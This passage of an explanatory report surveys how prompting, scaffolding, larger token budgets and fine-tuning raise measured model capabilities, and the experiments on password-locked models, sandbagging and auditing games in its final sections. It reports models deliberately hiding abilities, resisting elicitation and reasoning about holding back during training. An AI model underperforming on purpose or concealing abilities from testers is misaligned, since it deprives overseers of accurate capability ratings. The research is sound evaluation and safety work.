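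A developer can change a hosted model without changing its name, so a customer may credit a new prompt for a higher score that came from new weights. Wei and colleagues could say only that text-davinci-002 "presumably" corresponded to a particular model in OpenAI's publications. Kojima and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, using the same eight worked examples. They got 48.7%, while Wei and colleagues got 46.9%, although both teams got 15.6% with examples that showed only answers. OpenAI may have changed something between the tests, or the two teams may have extracted the final answers differently. The two-point difference is small compared with the thirty-point gain from worked examples, but it would obscure the gain from the automatically written prompt.

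Gains found after a model's release may get harder to check. ARC Prize expects developers to move general refinement loops "behind the API", onto their own computers. A customer's plain request would then already go through scaffolding that the customer can't see, and the "before" score would depend on it. Researchers can reduce the problem by running the old and new methods at the same time on a dated version of the model, or by using open weights.

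A starting score can also be too low for trivial reasons, such as the wording that asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with a plain prompt, far worse than guessing, and 54.8% with the sentence Kojima and colleagues added. When they changed only the words that asked for the final answer, the plain prompt scored 54.3%, and almost the whole gain disappeared. The same change raised the plain score on GSM8K only from 10.4% to 12.5%, so the arithmetic result is sound.

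When a task has no single right answer, scores depend heavily on the judge. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) tested scaffolding that helps a model with 27 billion weights write presentations for bankers. In a first comparison of the text alone, the model scored on average 17.5 to 36.4 points higher with the scaffolding than without it, depending on which AI model did the judging. Every judge favoured the scaffolding, so the improvement was probably real, but its size was unclear.

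### Test questions in the training data

A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well from memory. ARC Prize found signs of this when it verified Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour for each number. The Decoder reports that scores drop when models move from the public puzzles to those that ARC Prize withholds. Poetiq scored 75% with GPT-5.2 on public puzzles and 54% with Gemini 3 Pro on non-public puzzles.

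GPT-5 came out after the olympiad, so its training data could have included the questions. Huang and Yang argue that such a leak should raise both of its scores, because the same weights produce both. The argument is good but incomplete, since a long loop gives a model more chances to reach a solution it has partly memorized. Their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 don't depend on this argument, because both models came out before the contest.

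Whether memorised answers should count depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should discount them when checking whether a model can reason, but not when checking whether it can help with something harmful, because a dangerous instruction is just as useful to an attacker if the model memorised it.

### Missing failures

People tend to publish cases in which a model succeeded. Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether Astra was remarkably reliable, solving ten of, say, twelve problems, or rarely succeeded, solving ten of a thousand. Some publications also cover failures, such as *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which set out to record where the model fell short as well as where it helped.

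*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models rewrite their own scaffolding for ARC-AGI-3, using five games for development and 20 others for testing. The score rose by 20 points on one test game and fell by 15 on another. The average change was under 3 points, and the paper concluded that the gains were not reliable. Someone who published only the best game could have presented it as a striking new ability. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) was more favourable. It compared automatic changes to scaffolding with simply giving Claude Opus 4.8 more attempts, and found that the changes had clear benefits on the same kind of game.

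One way to avoid the problem is to fix the tasks in advance and count every run. *PLE* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 85 engineering tasks, three times in each of seven scaffolds, and gave a zero to any run that ended without a gradable result.

When failed attempts to find an ability go unreported, the reported cases can still show that a model has an ability, but they can't be used to estimate how often a released model has an ability its developer missed, or how large the typical gap is.

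The cases also come mostly from tasks where a program or an expert can quickly tell that an answer is right, such as proofs, puzzles, chess, code and finding security flaws. This is partly because loops and repeated attempts work best on such tasks, and partly because successes are easy to notice. Giving bad advice persuasively and planning a long project well are harder to check quickly, so a model could have become much better at either without anyone measuring the improvement.

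## How much prompting, tools and fine-tuning add after training

Since 2023, several groups have measured how much models gain from better methods across whole sets of tasks. The gains vary widely by task, and in recent models they come more from larger computing budgets than from clever prompts or scaffolding.

### Gains measured in training compute

Ten more points on school arithmetic may be a much smaller advance than ten more points on research mathematics, so raw scores are a poor way to compare methods. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into a common unit, training compute, which is the amount of computation a developer spends on training a model. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so one can ask how much larger a run would have given the same improvement as a new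 method. The answer is the method's compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *K*, without the method.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate the compute *K*′ that a model without the method would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide *K*′ by *K*.

Step-by-step prompting is a fairly clear example of a gain made after training. Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion weights on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took 540/62, or about 9, times as much compute. On the school word problems of GSM8K, prompting the smaller model with worked examples that included written steps raised its score by more than switching to the larger model did. The gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9 or more. The method required no training,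 but each answer took up to ten times as much computation because the model wrote more text.

Toolformer is a model with about 6 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The original training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations and the fine-tuning about 10¹⁹, less than a thousandth as many. On tests of facts and mathematics, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. The fine-tuning therefore helped as much as increasing the original training operations more than 20-fold, a gain above 20. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though one of the tools was a translation system.

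| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on several tests | None | 10 times |
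| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tasks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

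Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people who could not afford to train a leading model could therefore still improve one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. They took their figures mostly from the papers that introduced each method, and researchers tend to present a new method on tasks where it helps. The Toolformer comparison also involves two models with different designs and training data, so some of the difference may not come from tools. One can't multiply the gains together, because nobody knows how much the methods overlap. The unit also doesn't work for some new abilities. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it carry out chemical experiments, which a text-only program couldn't do with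 any amount of extra training.

### Scaffolding on agent tasks

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran experiments on 195 tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty one, and answering hard science questions. It gave each attempt up to 500,000 tokens, which was enough for the scores to level off.

With simple scaffolding, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks after only its original training. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30%. METR then spent months improving that version's scaffolding. It added tools for browsing and editing files, rewrote the prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose which action to take. The score rose to 38%, plus or minus about 6 points, so the improvement could have been due to chance.

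OpenAI raised the score from 5% to 30% by changing the model's weights before customers used that version. Only the 8-point rise from 30% to 38% resembles the gap that concerns a reviewer of a released model. It may understate that gap, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service and left many known techniques untried. METR's tasks also resembled work that OpenAI had already trained the model to do, whereas a dangerous ability might not. In guidelines published at the same time, METR (2024) tells testers to aim for the score a model could reach with a plausible amount of further prompting, tools and fine-tuning, rather than its current score.

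Scaffolding can also make a model worse. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest loop, with the same model inside.

Two years later, METR (2026) tested whether professional scaffolding lengthened models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model's success rate falls to a set level, usually half. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain loop and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's own scaffolding and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It then resampled its results at random many times to see how often each set-up came out ahead. Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of these samples, which is close to chance, and Codex beat METR's scaffolding in only 14.5%.

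METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex were built for programmers who check in regularly, whereas METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though nobody was there to reply. The result therefore shows that these tools add little to unsupervised work on METR's tasks, but not how much they add when a programmer is there to correct the model.

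### Larger computing budgets

Results on security exercises are less reassuring, since it is usually obvious whether an attempt has worked and many exercises can be restarted. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an open-weight model 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students. Their starting configuration solved 58% in one attempt. They then allowed eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of under $36, to improve the agent without outside help. The score rose to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

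Some of that gain comes from allowing several attempts instead of one. If every exercise had the same 58% chance of success, a second independent attempt would raise the score to 82%. Real exercises differ in difficulty, so repeating them helps less than this. According to the Princeton-led team, the published security tests for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied only the number of attempts, up to 12 for o3 and 30 for Claude.

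The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested larger budgets on much stronger models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public tests. They kept the scaffolding simple, had each model summarise its earlier work when the text grew too long, and let it submit answers repeatedly. The table compares scores at the largest budget testers normally use with scores at AISI's limit.

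| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | AISI's limit | Increase in budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 2 times | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
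| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

Budgets may still matter on software despite the small gains, because testers already use large budgets there and AISI could add little. On HealthBench, by contrast, the score hardly changed when the budget increased 625-fold. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because AISI used only 12 problems, and it varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

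AISI counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, so these scores assume that somebody can recognise the right one. When AISI scored only the first or last answer, most results fell. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, compared with 9.3 when it wasn't. An attacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, but someone asking for advice on a business plan does not.

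Large token budgets matter most in security. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the testing company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

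Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling over 4.6 doublings. At that rate, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens, 25 times as many as 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit understates what a model can do by cutting off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower security tasks, the strongest models' time horizon at 80% reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with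 50 million.

### Baselines that no longer exist

Gains from prompt wording have become harder to find. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a plain question with elaborate instructions on 100 school mathematics problems. The instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 88% to 97%. GPT-5 scored 97% either way, and on 1,317 problems it scored 2.4 points lower with the elaborate instructions than with a simple request to reason in steps.

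This is only weak evidence that wording has stopped mattering, because a model that already scores 97% can gain at most 3 points. A fair test would use problems that are as hard for GPT-5 as these were for GPT-4o.

The "before" score has also become doubtful. To measure what step-by-step reasoning adds, a tester needs answers written without it, and many models now reason without being asked. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing had stopped the model from writing out its reasoning anyway. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, step-by-step prompting added 2.7 points over answers it was only asked to keep short, and 16.0 points over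 answers it was forced to give directly.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A customer deciding whether to write a longer prompt needs the 2.7. The 16.0 shows how much the model depends on written reasoning, most of which it now does without being told. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the newest flagship models, so the gain that once came from prompting for it is now built into the product.

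### Old models and missing settings in published papers

Most people learn what AI can do from published studies, as the European Commission's raters did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education, science and other fields. They ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150.

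The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best publicly available model at the time of the test. That is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the papers' models and the best available ones grew by about 4 points a year. In the first months of 2026, 185 of 3,868 papers had still tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5.

The size of the lag is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the other tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a known score, the median lag was 3.52 points. Careful researchers may both report dates and choose newer models, in which case the true figure for all papers lies between 3.52 points and the estimate that includes assumed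 dates.

Most of this lag arises because the researchers used an older or cheaper model with different weights, so it is separate from the elicitation gap. The audit combines the two as the "publication elicitation gap". The papers' limited reporting of their methods does bear directly on elicitation. Of the papers available in full that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. For models that can use tools, 5.6% stated whether they had any. Just over 1% reported every setting that applied. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

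Readers can't correct for settings that nobody reported, and small losses compound. If nine settings each lower a model's score by a tenth, independently of one another, the model keeps 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its score. Gringras and Salahshoor work through a larger drop, in which a programming score falls from 80.8% to 9.9%. However, six of their nine steps are estimates, and several steps also switch to a weaker model, so the example shows how losses compound but doesn't measure an actual gap.

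They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models, but found no evidence of this. They also didn't repeat any of the tests with better models or methods, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change. A panel that assigned readiness levels from these papers would still be rating models its readers no longer use, often in configurations the panel could not identify.

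### The dispute over whether the gap is shrinking

Some AI safety researchers think the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Their main reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems a program can check. During this training, the model practises reasoning at length, using tools and checking its work, which users once had to elicit with prompts and scaffolding. METR's comparisons fit this view, as does McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models gain less from splitting a budget into ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with the split budget than with one long attempt.

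The argument is weaker for work that a program can't grade, such as running a small business. Its supporters accept this and propose assuming, as an upper limit, that better methods could make a model as good at such work as it already is at code and mathematics. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives a number only if someone can say which business tasks are as hard as which programming tasks, and no one has a good scale for that.

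Their opponents reply that companies move on to the next model long before anyone has explored the last one. They argue that in three years people will know far more about how to use today's models, just as they now know more about GPT-3, and that failing to imagine the new methods isn't evidence against them. They can cite the reasoning models, in which reinforcement learning raised scores far beyond what the step-by-step prompts of 2022 had achieved.

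Whether that last example counts depends on whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for telling the two apart, but so far it has been developed mainly through proofs and simple model cases. Until researchers can apply such a measure to large models, each side can classify the reasoning models in its own favour.

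Part of the disagreement disappears once one separates methods from budgets. Add a budget to the earlier formula, so that for fixed weights and a fixed task *C*(*b*, *M*) is the best score from the methods in *M* for at most *b* tokens. If testers used a budget *b* and later users have a larger budget *B*, then

gap = [*C*(*b*, *M* later) − *C*(*b*, *M* tested)] + [*C*(*B*, *M* later) − *C*(*b*, *M* later)].

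The first bracket is what better methods add at the old budget, and the second is what the larger budget adds. On checkable tasks, the evidence suggests that better methods now add little to models that a developer has trained well as agents. In security, the larger budget adds a lot, and the amount is growing. AISI found that for models released over the past year, time horizons rose about 60% faster when it measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If that is the rate at the small budget, the horizon doubles about every 2.9 months at the large one, and the ratio between the two horizons doubles roughly every eight months.

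To settle the rest, researchers would have to keep the weights of several generations of models and test each model twice, with the best methods from the month of its release and with the best methods from a year later. The budgets and the interval have to be the same for every model, since people have had years to experiment with GPT-4 and only weeks with the newest models. The optimists would be right in general if the first bracket shrank from one generation to the next on long, open-ended tasks that experts mark without giving the model feedback, but right only about the tasks that developers train for if it shrank only on code and mathematics. Either conclusion would depend on the models not withholding abilities on purpose.

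### How long a rating stays valid

A low score that people treat as the model's limit is the rating most likely to go out of date. The measurements give some idea of how soon that interpretation becomes wrong.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the strongest models' time horizon in AISI's security tests sevenfold. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the trend of one doubling every 4.7 months. Treating the low-budget score as the models' limit would therefore have underestimated them by about a year of progress, even though the larger budget required no new method and cost perhaps $10. The figure is rough because the estimated 14-hour time horizon exceeds the longest task in the set, which AISI notes takes a person 12 hours. Two models from spring 2026 also improved faster than the trend, which would make the gap shorter in months.

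A curve of scores against budgets can help estimate how long a rating will hold for users with limited money. Suppose the company in the opening case plans to add safeguards once its model can find half of the planted security flaws. Its testers find that the model needs 80 million tokens per program to reach this score, and the customers they worry about can afford 10 million. If the price of a token halves every eight months, those customers can afford 80 million after three halvings, or 24 months. If somebody publishes scaffolding that needs half as many tokens, they can reach the score eight months sooner. An attacker who can already afford 80 million tokens can reach it now, so the company has to decide whose budget the rating should assume.

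For unsupervised programming, METR's results suggest that a new scaffold alone is unlikely to overturn a careful rating, and that new weights are a better reason to test again. None of these studies measured persuasive advice or projects that take a person months, so they can't be used to estimate how long a low rating for either would stay valid.

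## Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model's weights could reach, so testers who find no hidden ability can't tell whether they searched badly or there was none to find. Some researchers therefore build a model with a known ability, hide that ability, and see whether testers can recover it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. To make one, they collected good answers from a strong model and poor answers from a much weaker one. They then fine-tuned a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate the weak model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what a tester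 who didn't know about the password would see.

The researchers used a password to lock the abilities of models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password, mainly in two ways.

One way to recover the hidden abilities was to fine-tune the model on correct answers. On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because its single-letter answers give the model much less to learn from than a page of code does. Examples from one field usually unlocked other fields too, even when each had its own password. Examples of a task the researchers had never locked did not help much.

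The other way to recover the hidden ability was reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. This often worked when the locked model already got some answers right. In mathematics, the weak model it imitated got so few answers right that there was almost nothing to reward.

Fine-tuning often failed to recover the full ability when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their password score, however many examples were used. This matters for dangerous abilities because nobody can write good examples for a model that is better than every available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, which makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks those abilities.

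### The Elicitation Game and a verdict that changed

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs. They tested these methods on password-locked models, using multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Some of the models also had circuit-breaking, a safety technique that diverts a model's internal activity away from forbidden answers. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning recovered hidden answers to the multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning recovered the programming ability, and steering failed on both. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

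Le and colleagues then tried a different kind of steering on the same released models. They set an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers as well as it can, whereas the earlier kind added a fixed amount to the signal. On the multiple-choice questions, this recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two of the models and 44% in a third. The method failed in their own copy of a circuit-broken model.

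A better steering method worked on the same released models, so the earlier finding that steering fails had underestimated it, just as a low score can underestimate a model. A ranking of elicitation methods therefore needs a date, as a readiness level does. The new method is limited in practice because it needs a few examples of the model answering at full strength. The researchers could get these because they had the password, but a tester looking for an ability that nobody has seen could not.

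### The UK auditing game

Hidden-ability experiments also help researchers prepare for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A low score would then reflect the model's strategy as well as the testers' methods. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that reward-based elicitation can fail on models trained to resist it, while fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovers the hidden ability. They also found that current leading models sometimes reason about holding back when they have enough information about their training. This reasoning falls short of successful sandbagging, but it is a reason for testers to use more than one kind of elicitation.

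In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether people could tell which models had a hidden ability. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which had a hidden ability. The team made two of the other three behave oddly, for example by using too many double negatives, so that they would look suspicious. A blue team of the same size, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also fine-tune the models.

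| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's confidence that it was hiding something | The same, once fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid ability on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid ability on security exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hid nothing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hid nothing | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hid nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would have got two or three right on average. It raised false alarms about all three harmless models at first, and still about two of them at the end. After the first phase it even declared itself confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. (The percentages may be exaggerated, since the team had to give at least 90% to a hiding model to win.)

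Expectations can mislead testers, as they did with Yew, a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. Prompting also misled the team, because unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of harmless models as much as those of models that were hiding abilities.

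Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the same test recovered the hidden ability in both Cedar and Oak, but the blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak's security exercises. It had trained Oak on other tasks and seen no improvement in security, so its confidence that Oak had a hidden ability there fell from 93% to 49%. Oak did have one, and its score rose by 35 percentage points when the researchers later trained it on one security example.

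The same training also helped some harmless models. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that hidden underperformance may be easier to remove than to detect. This is fairly good news for someone rating a model's abilities, because the rating depends on the best score, not on why the first score was low.

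The game also suggests that even the people who had hidden the abilities didn't know their models' ceiling, only a lower bound on it. Oak's password raised its security score by only 13 points, much less than the training did. Cedar, too, always did better after training on a test than with its password.

The results of the main game can't give reliable error rates because it had only one blue team and two hiding models, both made from the same Llama model. The blue team did better in an earlier practice game with simpler models. It caught one of the two hiding models, was moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

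### Models that are harder to unlock

Testers learn little from easy locks about how their methods would do on hard ones, so Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a more resistant model in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its hidden ability is finding security flaws in code, which is close to the ability the programmer found in September. The model reports only the kinds of flaw that a weaker model would also catch. The unreported flaws still appear in its private reasoning about as often as in the original model's, so the researchers know that it has kept the ability.

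The table gives the share of the harder flaws that three models reported under different elicitation methods.

| Method | Original model | Password-locked model | Finke and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questions from the weaker model | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Brief fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers to this task | 24% | 61% | 8% |

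Fine-tuning made the original model, whose abilities had not been hidden, much worse. Testers who fine-tune a model should therefore keep its earlier score and report the higher of the two, as the formula for *C* requires.

Finke and colleagues trained the new model with knowledge of most of the methods they would test it against, and larger amounts of some of those methods still unlocked it. So fine-tuning may still work, but the amount needed depends on how somebody hid the ability, and testers of an ordinary model can't look that up. *AuditBench* (2026) found a similar pattern for hidden behaviours, as opposed to abilities. Across its 56 models with 14 such behaviours, the usefulness of each auditing tool varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model.

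### Planted and natural abilities

These experiments can show that one method works better than another on the same locked model. It is less certain that the ranking holds for an ability that arose in ordinary training, and there are reasons to expect errors in both directions.

A planted ability may be easier to find. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do the locked task well, so the ability was probably easier to bring out than one a model learned incidentally. The lock can also be a simple switch. In their experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added by fine-tuning.

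An ability hidden on purpose may be harder to find, because the researchers trained the model not to show it. Nobody had trained text-davinci-002 to conceal its arithmetic, and adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to bring it out.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a case that researchers had not constructed. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

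The most reliable methods were to give the model plain text to continue instead of a chat message, to put truthful answers to other questions in the prompt, and to fine-tune it on general examples of honesty. None removed all the false answers. This experiment is more realistic than locking an ability behind a password, but a developer still trained the models to withhold the facts. The most that these methods could recover is also less certain, because a Qwen model may never have learned a fact that it never mentions.

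None of these studies required testers to think of the task, which was an essential step in September. The blue team received a list of tests, and Finke and colleagues' testers knew they were looking for flaws in code.

### Predicting abilities from weaker models

If fine-tuning can bring out an ability early, it might also help predict what the next model will do without fine-tuning. Scores without fine-tuning predict this poorly, because models often do no better than guessing on a task until a later, larger one suddenly improves. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict where that improvement begins.

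They measured a model's general strength by its loss *L*, the error it makes when predicting text, where lower is better. They described the score on a task as

score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0).

*B* is roughly the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and *A* is how fast the score rises after that. If *E* is 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.1 is still guessing, while one with a loss of 1.7 scores *B* + 0.2*A*. Fine-tuning raises *E*, so the ability shows up in weaker models, and more training examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift,

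*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^*α* + *c*,

where *D* is the number of training examples and *k*, *α* and *c* come from the data. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

They fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in its training, and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions held for models trained with about four times as much compute on MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, but only about twice as much on tests of common sense and grammar. They also predicted that Llama 2 would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at around 325 billion weights, but they could not check this because the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion.

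A more recent method gives the weak models help instead of training. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each word it writes. In the simplest version of their formula,

accuracy = *σ*(*β*₁*S* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃),

where *S* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More help has the same effect as more compute, so small models that would score nearly zero alone still provide data. Setting *H* to zero then predicts how a large model will do without help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many, to within 3 percentage points. The usual method was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the median error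 fell from 21 points to 4.3.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using records of successful coding agents to judge models that have not yet had agent training. Its three screening tests ranked ten models in nearly the same order as the models' later scores on real software problems.

Chance limits the accuracy of all such forecasts. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs at each of several model sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting points, yet the same ability appeared at different times in different runs, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared.

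These forecasts can show a developer that a low rating may not hold for its next model. They are less useful for the model already on sale, because they predict its score with an ordinary prompt, not with the best method anyone will find. They also need a named task with known solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues' most accurate forecast used a stronger model that was given the solution, and no model can be given the solution to a task that nobody can yet do.

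### Why more effort does not prove an inability

A search that finds nothing should be judged by the chance that it would have found the ability if it was there. Testers would like to report how hard they searched and have some amount of effort count as enough, but measures of effort such as hours, money, tokens, prompts and training examples don't show that chance.

The auditing game shows that hours spent can be a poor measure of how thorough a search was. After 160 hours without fine-tuning, the blue team was 25% confident that Cedar was hiding something. Training on single examples then raised its confidence to 96%. Judged by hours alone, the first search would have seemed more thorough. Outsiders may also succeed because they have "different intuitions about the model's strengths" (*Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026), which nobody has a unit to measure.

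Another approach is to increase the effort step by step and stop when the score levels off. This is reasonable for computing budgets, where scores on security tasks have risen fairly steadily with each doubling, but riskier for other methods. When Le and colleagues gradually moved the internal signal of one locked model towards its full-strength value, the score stayed flat until about 60% of the way and then jumped. Finke and colleagues' model reported at most 14% of the harder flaws through 384 steps of unrelated training, then 40% after 512. A tester who stopped at 384 steps would have seen a nearly flat curve and wrongly concluded that the score had levelled off. Both models had deliberate locks, and natural abilities may emerge more smoothly, but a tester can't tell from the flat part of a curve whether a jump will follow.

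A planted ability does give a detection rate, and a short calculation shows what that rate is worth. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can find half of the planted security flaws. Its testers search and fail. If their method misses such an ability 5% of the time, the chance that the model has it falls to

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) ≈ 2%.

If the method misses the ability half the time, the chance that the model has it is still about 18%. The company could estimate the miss rate with locked models, but even a method that recovered all of 20 planted abilities could have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate would cover only planted abilities, while the calculation needs the miss rate for natural ones. Testers could measure that rate only if they already knew which natural abilities they had missed.

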